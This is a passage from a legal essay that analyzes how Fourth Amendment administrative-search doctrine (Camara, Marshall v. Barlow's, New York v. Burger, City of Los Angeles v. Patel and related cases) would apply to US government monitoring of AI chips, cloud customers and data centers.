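# Administrative searches and the constitutional limits of monitoring AI compute in the United States

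## What monitoring AI compute involves and what the Fourth Amendment asks

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models, and the chips and data centers that supply it. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, and few firms can afford that many, so compute is one of the easier parts of AI development for a government to monitor. Since 2022 the United States has used export controls to decide where the best chips may go. Congress and the Commerce Department are considering further steps, such as checking where each chip is, requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, and sending inspectors into data centers.

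The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches by the government, and it protects businesses as well as homes. Much of the relevant law concerns administrative searches, such as a fire inspector's visit to a warehouse, which are meant to enforce regulations rather than find evidence of a crime. No court appears to have ruled on compulsory monitoring of AI compute, so any forecast of how courts would rule relies on analogy to cases about warehouses, mines, hotels and phone records.

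### Who holds what

Several parties each hold part of the information about any given chip. The chip maker, usually Nvidia, knows what it sold and to whom, but not necessarily where the chip went next. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes hearings in early December 2026 at which members of Congress pressed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that allegedly reached China through a buyer called Megaspeed. Huang denied knowing of any diversion.

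The owner of a data center controls the building and can tell which machines are in it, how much power they draw and who enters. The cloud company rents out time on the chips and may or may not own the building. It has its customers' billing details and basic technical data on how they use the hardware. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a cloud company could probably use this information to work out whether a customer's workload (the computation the customer runs) involves training a very large model, and how much compute it consumed. The company could not learn what data went into the training, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. Confidential computing, a hardware protection that keeps data encrypted during processing, can limit what the cloud company sees even further, though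 Heim and colleagues hope that customers could one day use it to prove facts about a workload without revealing the rest.

One firm often fills several of these roles. Google and Microsoft rent out chips and also use them to train their own models, and Meta supplies compute mostly to itself. Heim and colleagues would treat all of them as compute providers, so that a company could not escape oversight by labeling its usage internal.

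### Four places to look

Location checks on chips are meant to detect smuggling, since a sales record cannot confirm that a chip is still where the buyer promised to install it. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some way of checking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations, and location signals from the chip as possible methods.

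Customer identity matters because a foreign firm can use a chip without owning it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, gave this reason in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), noting that companies could get around limits on shipping chips by renting them in third countries. Heim and colleagues wanted cloud companies to keep records on domestic customers using frontier-scale compute too, but for a different reason, so that the government could spot safety risks within the country.

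Inspecting a building lets an official check claims that otherwise rest on a company's word. Heim and colleagues note that oversight of frontier AI often depends on self-reporting, which firms have growing incentives to misreport, and that American and European regulators had not yet developed practical random spot checks. Rules for powerful models often apply only above some amount of training compute, and a regulator cannot tell whether a developer has crossed that threshold without knowing something about the workloads run on the chips. Workloads also involve the information companies most want to keep from competitors.

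### What US law already compels

As of early December 2026, federal law requires little monitoring of AI compute, and nearly all of what it requires concerns chips and customers abroad. Exporters already needed a license to send advanced AI chips to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network did not fall under export controls at all, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

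The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since November 19, narrows that position. (The rule calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order.) Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that supplies a significant volume of compute to companies from the restricted countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the Bureau's measure of chip capability, at one data center or across linked ones. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly 15,800 units each, would reach that threshold, which is a small cluster by current standards. Data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters must investigate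 their customers' direct and indirect owners. Operators that were already selling such access have 90 days to get a license.

The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from that requirement if the exporter files reports. The license requirement for data centers exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts for online shops and social networks, so an operator who relies on that exemption has to know something about what the customer runs.

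No federal law yet requires a chip to report its location, a cloud company to routinely report its American customers to the government, or a data center to admit AI inspectors. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had begun to impose record-keeping duties on cloud companies with foreign customers, but the second Trump administration rescinded it at the outset, as The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* notes. Other proposals are pending. Supporters hope to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill, and Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a slate of chip bills on December 3. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that Hashim and colleagues call the strongest AI bill so far, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. A narrower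 bill would require AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint every year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) reports that this is now only voluntary.

The administration has so far preferred agreements with AI companies. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the labs agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. A company that freely consents to an inspection has no Fourth Amendment complaint about it, so the constitutional problem arises when a company refuses.

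### When monitoring counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures, and bars courts from issuing warrants without probable cause. It binds only the government, so a cloud company that logs its customers' usage to bill them has not searched anyone in the constitutional sense. But in Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Amendment to drug tests that private railroads carried out because federal regulations required them. By the same reasoning, a cloud company that examined workloads on federal orders would be acting for the government.

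Courts find that a search occurred when the government's conduct meets either of two tests, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). Under the property test, a search occurs when the government gets information "by physically intruding on a constitutionally protected area". Under the privacy test, it occurs when the government violates an expectation of privacy that the person actually holds and that society recognizes as reasonable. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the privacy test to phone location data that police obtained from Google. The justices held six to three that the police had conducted a search, according to *SCOTUS Holds Execution of Geofence Warrant is a Search Under Fourth Amendment* (2026), a notice for federal defense lawyers.

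An inspector who enters a locked server hall to count chips conducts a search under both the physical-intrusion test and the privacy test. A demand for electronic records involves no physical entry, so the argument there is about privacy. An order that switched off a chip remotely would raise the separate question of seizure, which the Congressional Research Service defines as meaningful interference with someone's possession of property.

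Observing a site from outside may not count as a search. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), Dow had let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspect two power plants at its 2,000-acre works in Midland, Michigan, and then refused a second visit. Instead of applying for a warrant, the agency hired a commercial photographer to photograph the site from aircraft at 12,000, 3,000 and 1,200 feet. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this was not a search, because the ground between the buildings was more like an open field than the yard around a house, and the camera was a conventional one used in mapmaking. Under the same reasoning, aerial pictures of a data center's roof and cooling plant would probably not be searches. Using sensors that revealed activity inside the buildings might be a search, because the majority stressed that the EPA's equipment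 was ordinary and accepted that Dow had a reasonable expectation of privacy inside its covered buildings.

Dow also argued that trade-secret law would have stopped a competitor from taking the pictures, so the EPA should not have been allowed to take them either. The Court rejected this argument because the agency wanted the photographs to regulate Dow, not to compete with it. AI companies are likely to invoke trade secrets if monitoring comes, but the decision suggests that keeping information secret from rivals does not by itself make observing it a search. The Court left open a claim under the Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation when the government takes property, if officials used a company's secrets to compete with it.

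### When a search is reasonable without suspicion

In a criminal investigation, a search is ordinarily reasonable only if a judge has issued a warrant based on probable cause, meaning good grounds to believe the search will turn up evidence of a crime. Routine regulation cannot work this way, because an official who plans to visit every large data center once a year has no reason to suspect any particular one.

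Until 1967 the Supreme Court left regulatory inspections largely outside the warrant rule. Then, in Camara v. Municipal Court (a home) and See v. City of Seattle (a commercial warehouse), it required a warrant whenever the occupant objects. Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases*, part of an annotated Constitution, quotes the Court's reason that it would be "surely anomalous" to protect people and their property fully only when officials suspect them of a crime. The Court weighed the public need for the inspection against the intrusion instead of requiring probable cause of the criminal kind, and courts have applied that test to such inspections since.

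A regulator who is refused entry usually needs an inspection warrant, a court order that rests on a neutral inspection plan and requires no suspicion of the particular business. In a few closely regulated industries, the regulator can inspect without a warrant if the scheme meets the Burger test, which requires a substantial government interest, a need for warrantless inspections, and rules that adequately substitute for a warrant. The Court has also recognized "special needs" beyond normal law enforcement. It upheld the railroad drug tests in Skinner on that ground, partly because railroad workers were already used to heavy regulation. In Delaware v. Prouse (1979), however, the Court rejected random stops of cars to check licenses and registrations because the gain in safety did not outweigh the intrusion on drivers.

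The purpose of a search can also change partway through. Under Michigan v. Tyler (1978), firefighters may enter a burning building without a warrant, but investigators who come back later to find the cause need an administrative warrant. If they then have probable cause to suspect arson and want more evidence for a prosecution, they need a criminal search warrant, although what they found up to that point remains admissible. The purpose of compute inspections could change in this way regularly, since a rack of chips may be missing because of a bookkeeping error or smuggling.

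### Who may object

Fourth Amendment rights belong to whoever's property or privacy the search invades. Companies have these rights in a weaker form than individuals. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated in Dow that business owners have a right to be free from unreasonable official entries, but that the government has "greater latitude" to inspect commercial property without a warrant because owners expect less privacy there than at home.

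The leading case on government demands for information, as opposed to entry onto premises, is United States v. Morton Salt Co. (1950). The Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to file reports showing that they were complying with an earlier order. When the companies objected, the Court sided with the agency and said that corporations cannot claim the same right to privacy as individuals. A demand for corporate information stands if the agency has authority to make the inquiry, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. These conditions are not hard to meet, which is a reason to expect courts to accept a duty to file reports more readily than a duty to admit inspectors.

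A cloud company and its customer hold separate Fourth Amendment rights, and ordinarily neither can assert the other's. The company can object to a search of its buildings, machines and business records. The customer can object to a search of the code, data and models it keeps on rented machines. In City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), hotel owners objected in their own right to police demands for their guest registers. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), a customer objected after phone companies had handed over records that traced his movements. A customer who objects must overcome the third-party doctrine, the rule that people usually lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to another party. So a monitoring rule could violate the cloud company's rights but not the customer's, or the reverse.

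If a customer installs its own chips in a rented hall, an inspector who opens those machines has to consider the customer's property rights as well as the landlord's. Where one firm owns the building and the chips and trains its own models, no third party holds the records, so the government has to deal with that firm's rights directly. Foreign firms abroad have the weakest protection. The Supreme Court held in United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez (1990) that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a nonresident foreigner's property in another country, which helps explain why a rule aimed at overseas data centers is comparatively safe from a Fourth Amendment challenge.

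### Bringing a challenge

A company can claim that a monitoring law is invalid as written, which lawyers call a facial challenge, or invalid as officials have applied it to that company. A successful facial challenge invalidates the provision for everyone, so the challenger must generally show that the law is unconstitutional in all its applications. Some lawyers had read Sibron v. New York (1968) to rule out facial challenges under the Fourth Amendment, since reasonableness depends so much on the facts. The Court rejected that reading in Patel, saying that facial challenges are "not categorically barred or especially disfavored", as Justia quotes the opinion, though they are unlikely to succeed where it is substantially unclear what a statute authorizes.

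How Congress drafts a law will therefore affect how early a case can start. A statute that authorized warrantless entry to data centers and punished refusal would invite an immediate facial challenge. The Chip Security Act is less open to an early challenge. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a non-lawyer's reading of the text that a House committee passed in March, points out that on-site audits are only one of about four mechanisms and that the Commerce Department would choose among them. A court would probably wait for that choice before considering a challenge.

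The remedy a challenger seeks depends on the harm. A criminal defendant asks the court to suppress the evidence, meaning to keep it out of the trial. SCOTUSblog's *Chatrie v. United States* lists as the petition's second issue whether the rule that excludes such evidence should apply to what the police got from Google. A business under inspection usually faces no trial, and suppression would not remedy the inspection itself or the loss of a secret. It therefore seeks an injunction, a court order that stops the government from going ahead. Dow won an injunction in the trial court that barred the EPA from taking more photographs and from copying or releasing the ones it had, but the court of appeals reversed.

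A company can also refuse entry and argue its case when the government responds, but the consequences of refusing vary widely. Under the mine-safety law that the Court upheld in Donovan v. Dewey (1981), officials who were turned away had to go to court, where the mine operator could raise its objections. A Los Angeles hotel owner who withheld the guest register risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine with no chance to be heard first. For a chip exporter or an overseas data center, losing a license could cost far more than any fine, so seeking an early injunction is more attractive than refusing entry. Suppression would matter again if an inspection led to a smuggling prosecution.

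## Routine business inspections: Marshall v. Barlow's and the inspection warrant

In Frank v. Maryland (1959), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Baltimore could convict a homeowner for refusing to admit a health inspector who had no warrant. The majority thought such inspections touched at most the edges of what the Constitution protects. The Court abandoned that view in June 1967 in Camara and See. The rule it adopted in those cases still governs most regulators who want to enter private business premises, so it is the natural starting point for data centers.

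### Camara and See

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) began with a routine annual housing inspection in San Francisco. The building's manager told the inspector that the ground-floor tenant was living in the back of his unit, which the building's permit apparently did not allow. The tenant refused to let the inspector in without a warrant, refused again two days later, and refused a third time when two inspectors told him that the law required him to admit them. The city then charged him with an offense punishable by up to six months in jail and a $500 fine, with each day of violation counted separately.

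The Court held that the city could not prosecute him for insisting on a warrant. On the same day, in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), it extended the rule to the parts of business premises that are closed to the public. The operator of a locked warehouse had received a suspended $100 fine for refusing entry to a fire inspector making a citywide canvass. Three justices dissented in both cases.

The San Francisco tenant also argued that an inspector should need probable cause to believe that his particular unit violated the housing code. The Court disagreed, reasoning that probable cause depends on the public interest behind a search. Police looking for stolen goods have no good reason to search a whole city, so they must show that the goods are probably in a particular dwelling. A housing department wants every building to meet the code, and the experts agreed that only periodic inspection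 of all buildings would achieve that. A judge may therefore issue an inspection warrant if "reasonable legislative or administrative standards" call for inspecting that building. The standards can be based on the time since the last visit, the type of building or the condition of the neighborhood.

The U.S. Supreme Court gave several reasons for finding such inspections reasonable, and some apply to compute better than others. One was that no other method would work, since an inspector cannot see faulty wiring from the street, and the same is true of chips in a server rack. Another was that the inspections were not personal and did not aim to find evidence of crime. Inspecting a server hall intrudes less on private life than inspecting an apartment, but a count of chips might well be aimed at finding smugglers. The Court also relied on the long history of public acceptance of such inspections,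 which inspections of AI data centers lack.

Officials can still act without a warrant in an emergency, for example to seize spoiled food. In See, the Court declined to question licensing programs that require an inspection before a business opens or a product goes on sale, saying that courts would judge challenges to them case by case. The government could cite that passage to defend a law that required an inspection to get a license to operate a data center, though the Court did not say that every such condition would be valid.

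### The inspector in Pocatello

Marshall v. Barlow's (1978) tested the rule against a much larger federal program. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 allowed inspectors to enter the work areas of nearly any employer in the country without a warrant. In September 1975, an inspector visited Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. Bill Barlow, who ran the firm, asked whether anyone had complained about it. The inspector said no and explained that the firm had come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow asked for a warrant and, when the inspector did not have one, sent him away. The government got a court order for the inspection three months later, but Barlow refused again and sued to stop it.

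The Labor Department argued that a warrant requirement would ruin the surprise of inspections. An employer who turned an inspector away would have time to fix or hide a hazard, such as a missing machine guard, before the inspector returned with a warrant. The Court rejected this argument because it expected most employers to consent, and because the department's own regulations already told inspectors to seek a court order when an employer refused, so the department had accepted some delay. If surprise was important, the department could get a warrant without notifying the employer and bring it on the first visit. The Court had already left open the possibility of warrants before any refusal in See, because "surprise may often be a crucial aspect" of inspecting businesses.

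Getting a warrant in advance would probably work for data centers too. An operator could shut down a training run within minutes of seeing an inspector, and could move a few servers overnight, but an inspector who arrived with a warrant would not have to leave to get one and come back.

It was less clear that businesses would consent. In his 1967 dissent Justice Tom Clark pointed to Portland, Oregon, where home inspections were voluntary and occupants had refused 2,540 of 16,171 visits, or about one in six. He feared that warrant applications would swamp the courts. That worry may have had merit for cities, since Seattle alone made more than 85,000 fire inspections of commercial and industrial buildings in 1965. It has little force for large AI data centers, which are so much less numerous that a regulator could apply for a warrant for every visit without much trouble.

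The main problem with the 1970 Act was the discretion it gave inspectors. According to Justia's summary of the decision, the law covered practically every business in interstate commerce, and inspectors could choose without limit which ones to visit and when. The government cited earlier cases allowing warrantless inspections of liquor and firearms dealers, but the Court treated those trades as exceptions with a long tradition of close supervision.

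To get a warrant, the agency had only to show that it had chosen the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria. The Court suggested that a plan might be based on how employees were spread across the industries in an area and how often the agency wanted to inspect each type of business. A plan to visit every data center above a certain size once a year would qualify, as would a random draw from a list. An official who picked a company because its chief executive had criticized the administration would have no neutral plan to show the judge. The agency can also get a warrant with specific evidence of a violation at one business, even if that evidence falls short of probable cause in the criminal sense. A tip that a data center had more chips than its operator had reported might be enough.

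### Demanding records instead of entry

Often a regulator does not need to enter a building, because the information it wants is in a company's files. It can then issue an administrative subpoena, a written order to produce documents that comes from the agency rather than a judge. The demand must be limited and relevant, much as in Morton Salt, so that complying is not unreasonably burdensome. An inspector in the field cannot issue and enforce a subpoena on the spot, and the recipient can have a judge review the demand before facing any penalty for refusing. In See, the U.S. Supreme Court used the subpoena as its model for physical inspections, because it thought it would be odd if demands for documents had these limits and physical entry did not.

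In practice, the limits on administrative subpoenas favor the agency. In Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling (1946), the Labor Department wanted records from two newspaper publishers to find out whether they were breaking the federal wage law. The publishers objected that the agency first had to prove that the law covered them. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the agency could use its subpoena to find out whether it did. It saw no need for the probable cause that a warrant requires, because no officer had tried to enter the publishers' premises and so there had been no actual search. The Court required only that Congress had authorized the investigation for a lawful purpose and that the documents were relevant and not excessive.

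Under that holding, if Congress gave a regulator subpoena power, the regulator could demand the records that would show whether a developer had crossed a rule's training-compute threshold. The developer could not refuse merely because the regulator had not yet proved that the rule applied to it.

Four years later, in the Morton Salt case, the salt producers complained that the Federal Trade Commission was on a "fishing expedition". The U.S. Supreme Court assumed they were right and ruled for the agency anyway. It compared an agency's power to that of a grand jury, which can investigate on suspicion alone, or "even just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. That power still has limits. The Court had warned in Oklahoma Press that official prying can take up a lot of a business's time and money, and that it can become persecution "when carried beyond reason". A demand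 for every log a cloud company had ever kept would be open to attack on those grounds, but a request for monthly totals of chip use by large customers probably would not.

The right to review before a penalty is a stronger protection, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *Spirit Aerosystems v. Paxton* (2025) illustrates. The Texas attorney general had demanded records from a maker of airplane fuselages under a century-old law that required companies to hand them over "immediately". A company that refused could lose its right to do business in Texas, and the responsible manager could go to jail for up to 180 days. The attorney general argued that companies would still get a hearing, since he would have to go to court to impose a penalty.

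The judges disagreed, because a company that lost such a case would face the penalty at once, with no chance to comply after learning that the demand was lawful. The attorney general usually allowed a few weeks, but that did not matter because he could withdraw the extra time whenever he liked. By then the Texas Supreme Court had read a right to earlier review into the law, so the Fifth Circuit lifted the injunction the company had won and sent the case back. A chip exporter could raise the same objection to a federal rule that let it contest a demand for records only by risking its license.

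### When an inspection is really a criminal investigation

An inspection warrant is much easier to get than a criminal search warrant, which gives officials a reason to present a criminal investigation as an inspection. In *In re Sealed Search Warrant Application* (2025), Magistrate Judge Andrew Edison of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas concluded that the government had done this. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) wanted to enter a private business, including its locked rooms, to find and arrest people who might be in the country unlawfully, and to investigate whether the owner made a practice of hiring them. ICE relied on *Blackie's House of Beef v. Castillo* (1981), in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., had approved an inspection warrant for a similar raid.

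Edison refused the warrant. The 1981 court had reasoned that the raid was not like a criminal investigation because employers faced no penalty for hiring unauthorized workers. Congress made such hiring a crime in 1986, so Edison called the proposed search "inherently criminal". He added that inspection warrants are for property, and that "People are not documents or safety hazards." He also found the request too broad, because the government had identified particular employees it suspected but asked to look anywhere on the premises for anyone who might be in the country unlawfully. According to Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, Edison denied a second, similar application on June 9, 2025.

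One magistrate judge made these decisions, and they bind no other court. The government could apply again. The federal appeals court for the western states had followed Blackie's in 1986, shortly before the law changed.

Edison's first reason also goes further than the Supreme Court has gone. In Camara, the Court observed that cities enforced fire, health and housing codes through criminal prosecution, yet it still allowed inspection warrants for them. So criminal penalties alone cannot rule out an inspection warrant. If they did, a regulator could hardly ever get one to count chips, since willful violations of export controls are crimes. A better reading is that the Texas application failed because the agents meant to build a criminal case against a particular employer and arrest people on the spot. A yearly count of chips at every large data center would be quite different. A visit to one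 operator whom the Commerce Department already suspected of smuggling would be more like the Texas raid, and seeking a criminal warrant would be safer there.

The government has had more success obtaining records. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Delaware (2026), announced that on April 13 a federal judge had enforced a Homeland Security subpoena in another investigation of unauthorized employment, requiring Delaware's labor department to produce documents about several named businesses. The judge applied the undemanding test from the 1940s, finding that the investigation had a legitimate purpose and that the documents were relevant.

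Immigration enforcement has also made the term "administrative warrant" ambiguous. Greenberg Traurig's *A Workplace Hypothetical* distinguishes the warrants in the Blackie's line, which a judge signs, from ICE's own forms, which only agency officials sign and which do not entitle agents to enter private areas of a workplace without the employer's consent. *DHS Pauses ICE Home Entries Under Administrative Warrants* (Bublé 2026) reported that the Homeland Security secretary had paused the use of ICE's warrants to enter private property but had not revoked the policy. An inspection warrant under Camara and Barlow's must come from a neutral judge, so a form signed at the Commerce Department would not qualify.

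### What a warrant without suspicion protects

Some justices have thought that the judge's signature adds little. Clark called the new warrants "paper warrants" that a willing magistrate would issue with a rubber stamp, and he said that they degraded the Fourth Amendment. He suggested that the agency might as well issue the warrants itself if the only question was whether a building fell within its plan. The dissenters in Barlow's similarly complained that the Court was diluting the warrant clause, and they would have asked only whether the inspection was reasonable. In Griffin v. Wisconsin (1987), the Court conceded that it had "arguably come to permit an exception" to the rule that every warrant requires probable cause.

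The U.S. Supreme Court replied in Camara that, without a warrant, the occupant cannot know whether the law requires an inspection of the premises, how far the inspector may search, or whether the inspector is authorized to be there. A judge can check all of this without second-guessing the agency's decision to inspect the whole area. Clark answered that the occupant could look at the inspector's identification and telephone a supervisor. But the supervisor works for the agency seeking entry, and an occupant who still had doubts after the call would have to let the inspector in or risk prosecution.

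The reply is convincing, but it covers only part of what an AI company might worry about. A warrant based on a neutral plan makes it hard for an official to single out a disfavored company or go beyond the areas the judge has approved. It gives much less protection against the plan itself. If Congress decided that inspectors should visit every large data center each year, a judge would have little ground for refusing any one application. The company's best hope would be to persuade the judge to narrow what the inspectors could open or copy. Judges do sometimes refuse, as Edison did twice, but the request before him was unusually broad.

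## Closely regulated industries: New York v. Burger and Los Angeles v. Patel

Barlow's kept an exception for a few trades that the government can inspect without a warrant. The Supreme Court has recognized four: selling liquor, dealing in guns, mining, and dismantling cars for parts. The Court calls these trades closely regulated and reasons that people who enter them know inspectors will come, so they cannot expect much privacy on their business premises. If AI compute counted as closely regulated, Congress could authorize warrantless inspections of data centers, provided that the scheme also met the Burger test.

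### Liquor, guns and mines

The exception dates from *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970). The Tenth Circuit recounted the facts of that case in *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), an appeal about a dog kennel. A federal tax agent was a guest at a party held by a New York caterer licensed to serve alcohol, and noticed a possible tax violation. Agents returned later and asked the company's president to open a locked liquor storeroom. When he refused, an agent broke the lock, and they took bottles they suspected had been illegally refilled.

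The Supreme Court reasoned that Congress could authorize warrantless inspections of liquor dealers because such inspections had a long history in England and the colonies. Congress had allowed them for distillers and importers in 1791, the year the states ratified the Fourth Amendment. But the caterer won because the statute punished refusal of entry with a fine and did not authorize agents to break in.

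Federal gun regulation had no such history when the Court decided United States v. Biswell (1972). A Treasury agent and a city policeman visited a pawnshop whose owner held a federal license to sell sporting weapons. The owner unlocked his gun storeroom after the agent told him the law allowed the inspection, and the agent found two sawed-off rifles. The Court upheld the search because gun control was important to preventing violent crime and because a dealer who chooses to accept a federal license knows that inspectors will want to see his records and stock. The Court also thought surprise was essential, because a dealer can hide a gun much faster than a landlord can correct a building code violation.

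In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a quarry company turned away a mine inspector who had come to check whether it had corrected earlier violations. Federal law required at least four unannounced inspections a year of underground mines and two of surface mines. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the scheme because Congress had found mining to be among the country's most hazardous industries, the safety standards were all in writing, and mine operators knew the minimum number of inspections to expect each year.

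The quarry company also argued that stone quarries had come under federal regulation only in 1966, so they had no tradition of close supervision. The Court agreed that the length of regulation was often important but said it could not be the only criterion. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the government could never inspect a new and dangerous industry, such as nuclear power, without a warrant, however carefully it designed the program. This remark is the government's best authority for treating AI compute as closely regulated.

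### The junkyard in Brooklyn

Joseph Burger ran a junkyard on an open lot in Brooklyn, behind a high metal fence, where he took cars apart and sold the parts. Around noon on November 17, 1982, five plainclothes officers from the police department's auto crimes division came in and asked for his license and his "police book", the record of vehicles and parts that New York law required dismantlers to keep. He had neither. The officers said they would inspect the yard, and he did not object. They copied identification numbers from several cars and parts, ran them through a police computer, and found that some were stolen.

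New York's highest court held that the inspection statute was unconstitutional because it let police search solely for evidence of crime. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *New York v. Burger* (1987). It first found that dismantling cars was a closely regulated business. A dismantler needed a license, paid a fee, kept the police book, displayed a registration number, and faced criminal penalties for breaking the rules. Many other states had similar laws; the Tenth Circuit later counted 38 in the Court's list. The New York statute dated only from 1973, and its inspection clause from 1979, but the Court treated dismantlers as a new branch of the junk trade, which city officials had inspected without warrants for at least 140 years.

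Being closely regulated was not enough by itself. The Court set out three conditions that a warrantless inspection scheme must also meet:

- **The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business.** Thieves had stolen more than 130,000 cars in the state in 1976, and dismantlers were the main market for stolen parts.
- **Warrantless inspections must be necessary to the scheme.** Stolen parts often pass through a junkyard quickly, so the Court thought that inspections had to be frequent and unannounced.
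- **The rules must adequately replace a warrant.** Owners must be able to tell from the law that inspections will happen and what they cover, and the law must limit the inspectors' discretion. The New York statute allowed inspections only during business hours, and only of the required records and the vehicles and parts they covered.

The statute set no limit on how often police could inspect a given yard. The Court considered this relevant but not decisive.

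Justice William Brennan wrote in dissent that the majority had found close regulation in "the barest of administrative schemes". He pointed out that New York City also licensed bowling alleys, laundries, locksmiths and sidewalk cafes, and argued that if a license and a record book amounted to close regulation, few businesses would escape it. He noted that nobody could explain why the police had picked Burger's yard that day, and that if they needed surprise, they could get a warrant without telling the owner. New York's highest court later rejected the whole exception under the state constitution in People v. Scott (1992). A state constitution cannot restrain federal inspectors, but a state's own compute-inspection law might likewise have to meet a stricter standard than Burger's.

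### Hotel registers and the chance to object

*Burger* made the exception look easy to expand. The Court did not take up the question again until *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, car and method of payment, keep the record for 90 days, and show it to any police officer who asked. According to PBS's *High court voids routine police check hotel registries*, the city argued that criminals would avoid budget motels if they knew that police could see the register at a moment's notice. Motel operators sued, and the Court struck down the inspection requirement 5–4.

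Justice Sonia Sotomayor's majority opinion started from the ordinary rule for administrative searches of businesses that are not closely regulated. Unless the owner consents or there is an emergency, the owner must have a chance for precompliance review, in which a neutral decision-maker rules on the search demand before the owner can be penalized for refusing it. Los Angeles hotel owners had no such chance, because police could arrest them on the spot. Even if officers had searched an owner's register ten times a day for three months and found nothing, the owner would still risk arrest by refusing another search.

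The U.S. Supreme Court required only a small change to cure the defect. An officer could issue a subpoena, usually a simple form, without probable cause. A hotel that objected could ask an administrative law judge to cancel it, and if the officer reasonably suspected that the owner would alter the register before the hearing, the officer could guard it until then. The Court expected objections to be rare. A Justice Department report had counted about 335 federal powers to issue administrative subpoenas in 2002, so agencies were already used to this procedure. Stanford Law School's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a comment written the week of the decision, concluded that the police could no longer check a register at any time without a particular reason, but that the city could offer something like a subpoena instead.

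In Patel, the Court did not question Los Angeles's power to make hotels keep a guest register. By the same reasoning, a law could require a data center to keep an inventory of its chips and let officials demand to see it, so long as the operator could get a ruling on the demand before being punished.

Los Angeles also argued that it did not have to offer any review because hotels were closely regulated. The Court disagreed, noting that it had recognized only four such industries in 45 years and that hotels, unlike those four, posed no "clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Hotels had to hold a license, collect taxes, post their rates and change the sheets, but many other businesses faced similar rules. If such rules were enough, the Court said, it would be hard to think of a business that was not closely regulated. It cited a brief from Google on this point, so at least one company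 that now runs large AI data centers has already argued for a narrow exception.

The Court added that the ordinance would have failed the Burger test even if hotels had been closely regulated. Warrantless inspections were unnecessary because police could use surprise warrants to stop owners from falsifying their registers. The ordinance also did not limit which hotels the police could visit or how often.

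Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent was strongest on the frequency of searches. The majority had contrasted the Los Angeles ordinance with the mine law, which required at least four inspections a year, and the junkyard law, which provided for inspections on a "regular basis". Scalia observed that ten searches a day would satisfy both. He also thought the intrusion was minor, since officers could look at only one business record and could not enter private areas. He would have let courts deal with harassment case by case, and he found it odd that the majority would rather let an officer seize a register than read it.

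Scalia was right that the New York statute in Burger constrained the police hardly more than the Los Angeles ordinance did. But the majority did not overrule Burger, so lower courts have had to follow two decisions that are hard to reconcile. Little noted at the time, in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, that the Court appeared to be cutting back its doctrine on closely regulated industries.

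### When finding crime is the main purpose

A warrantless inspection program also has to be a genuine regulatory program. In Burger, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a regulatory scheme can have the same ultimate goal as a criminal law, such as reducing car theft, if it pursues that goal by regulating a business. New York's statute was meant to keep dismantlers honest and make parts traceable. The program was valid even though the inspectors were police officers with the power to arrest and found evidence of other crimes.

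Two later cases mark the limit. In Indianapolis v. Edmond (2000), police stopped cars at roadblocks to look for illegal drugs, without suspecting any particular driver. The Court held the program unconstitutional because its primary purpose was ordinary crime control. In Ferguson v. City of Charleston (2001), a public hospital tested pregnant patients for cocaine and passed positive results to the police. The city said that it ultimately wanted to get the women into treatment, but the Court held that testing them without their consent was unconstitutional because the immediate objective was to produce evidence for law enforcement.

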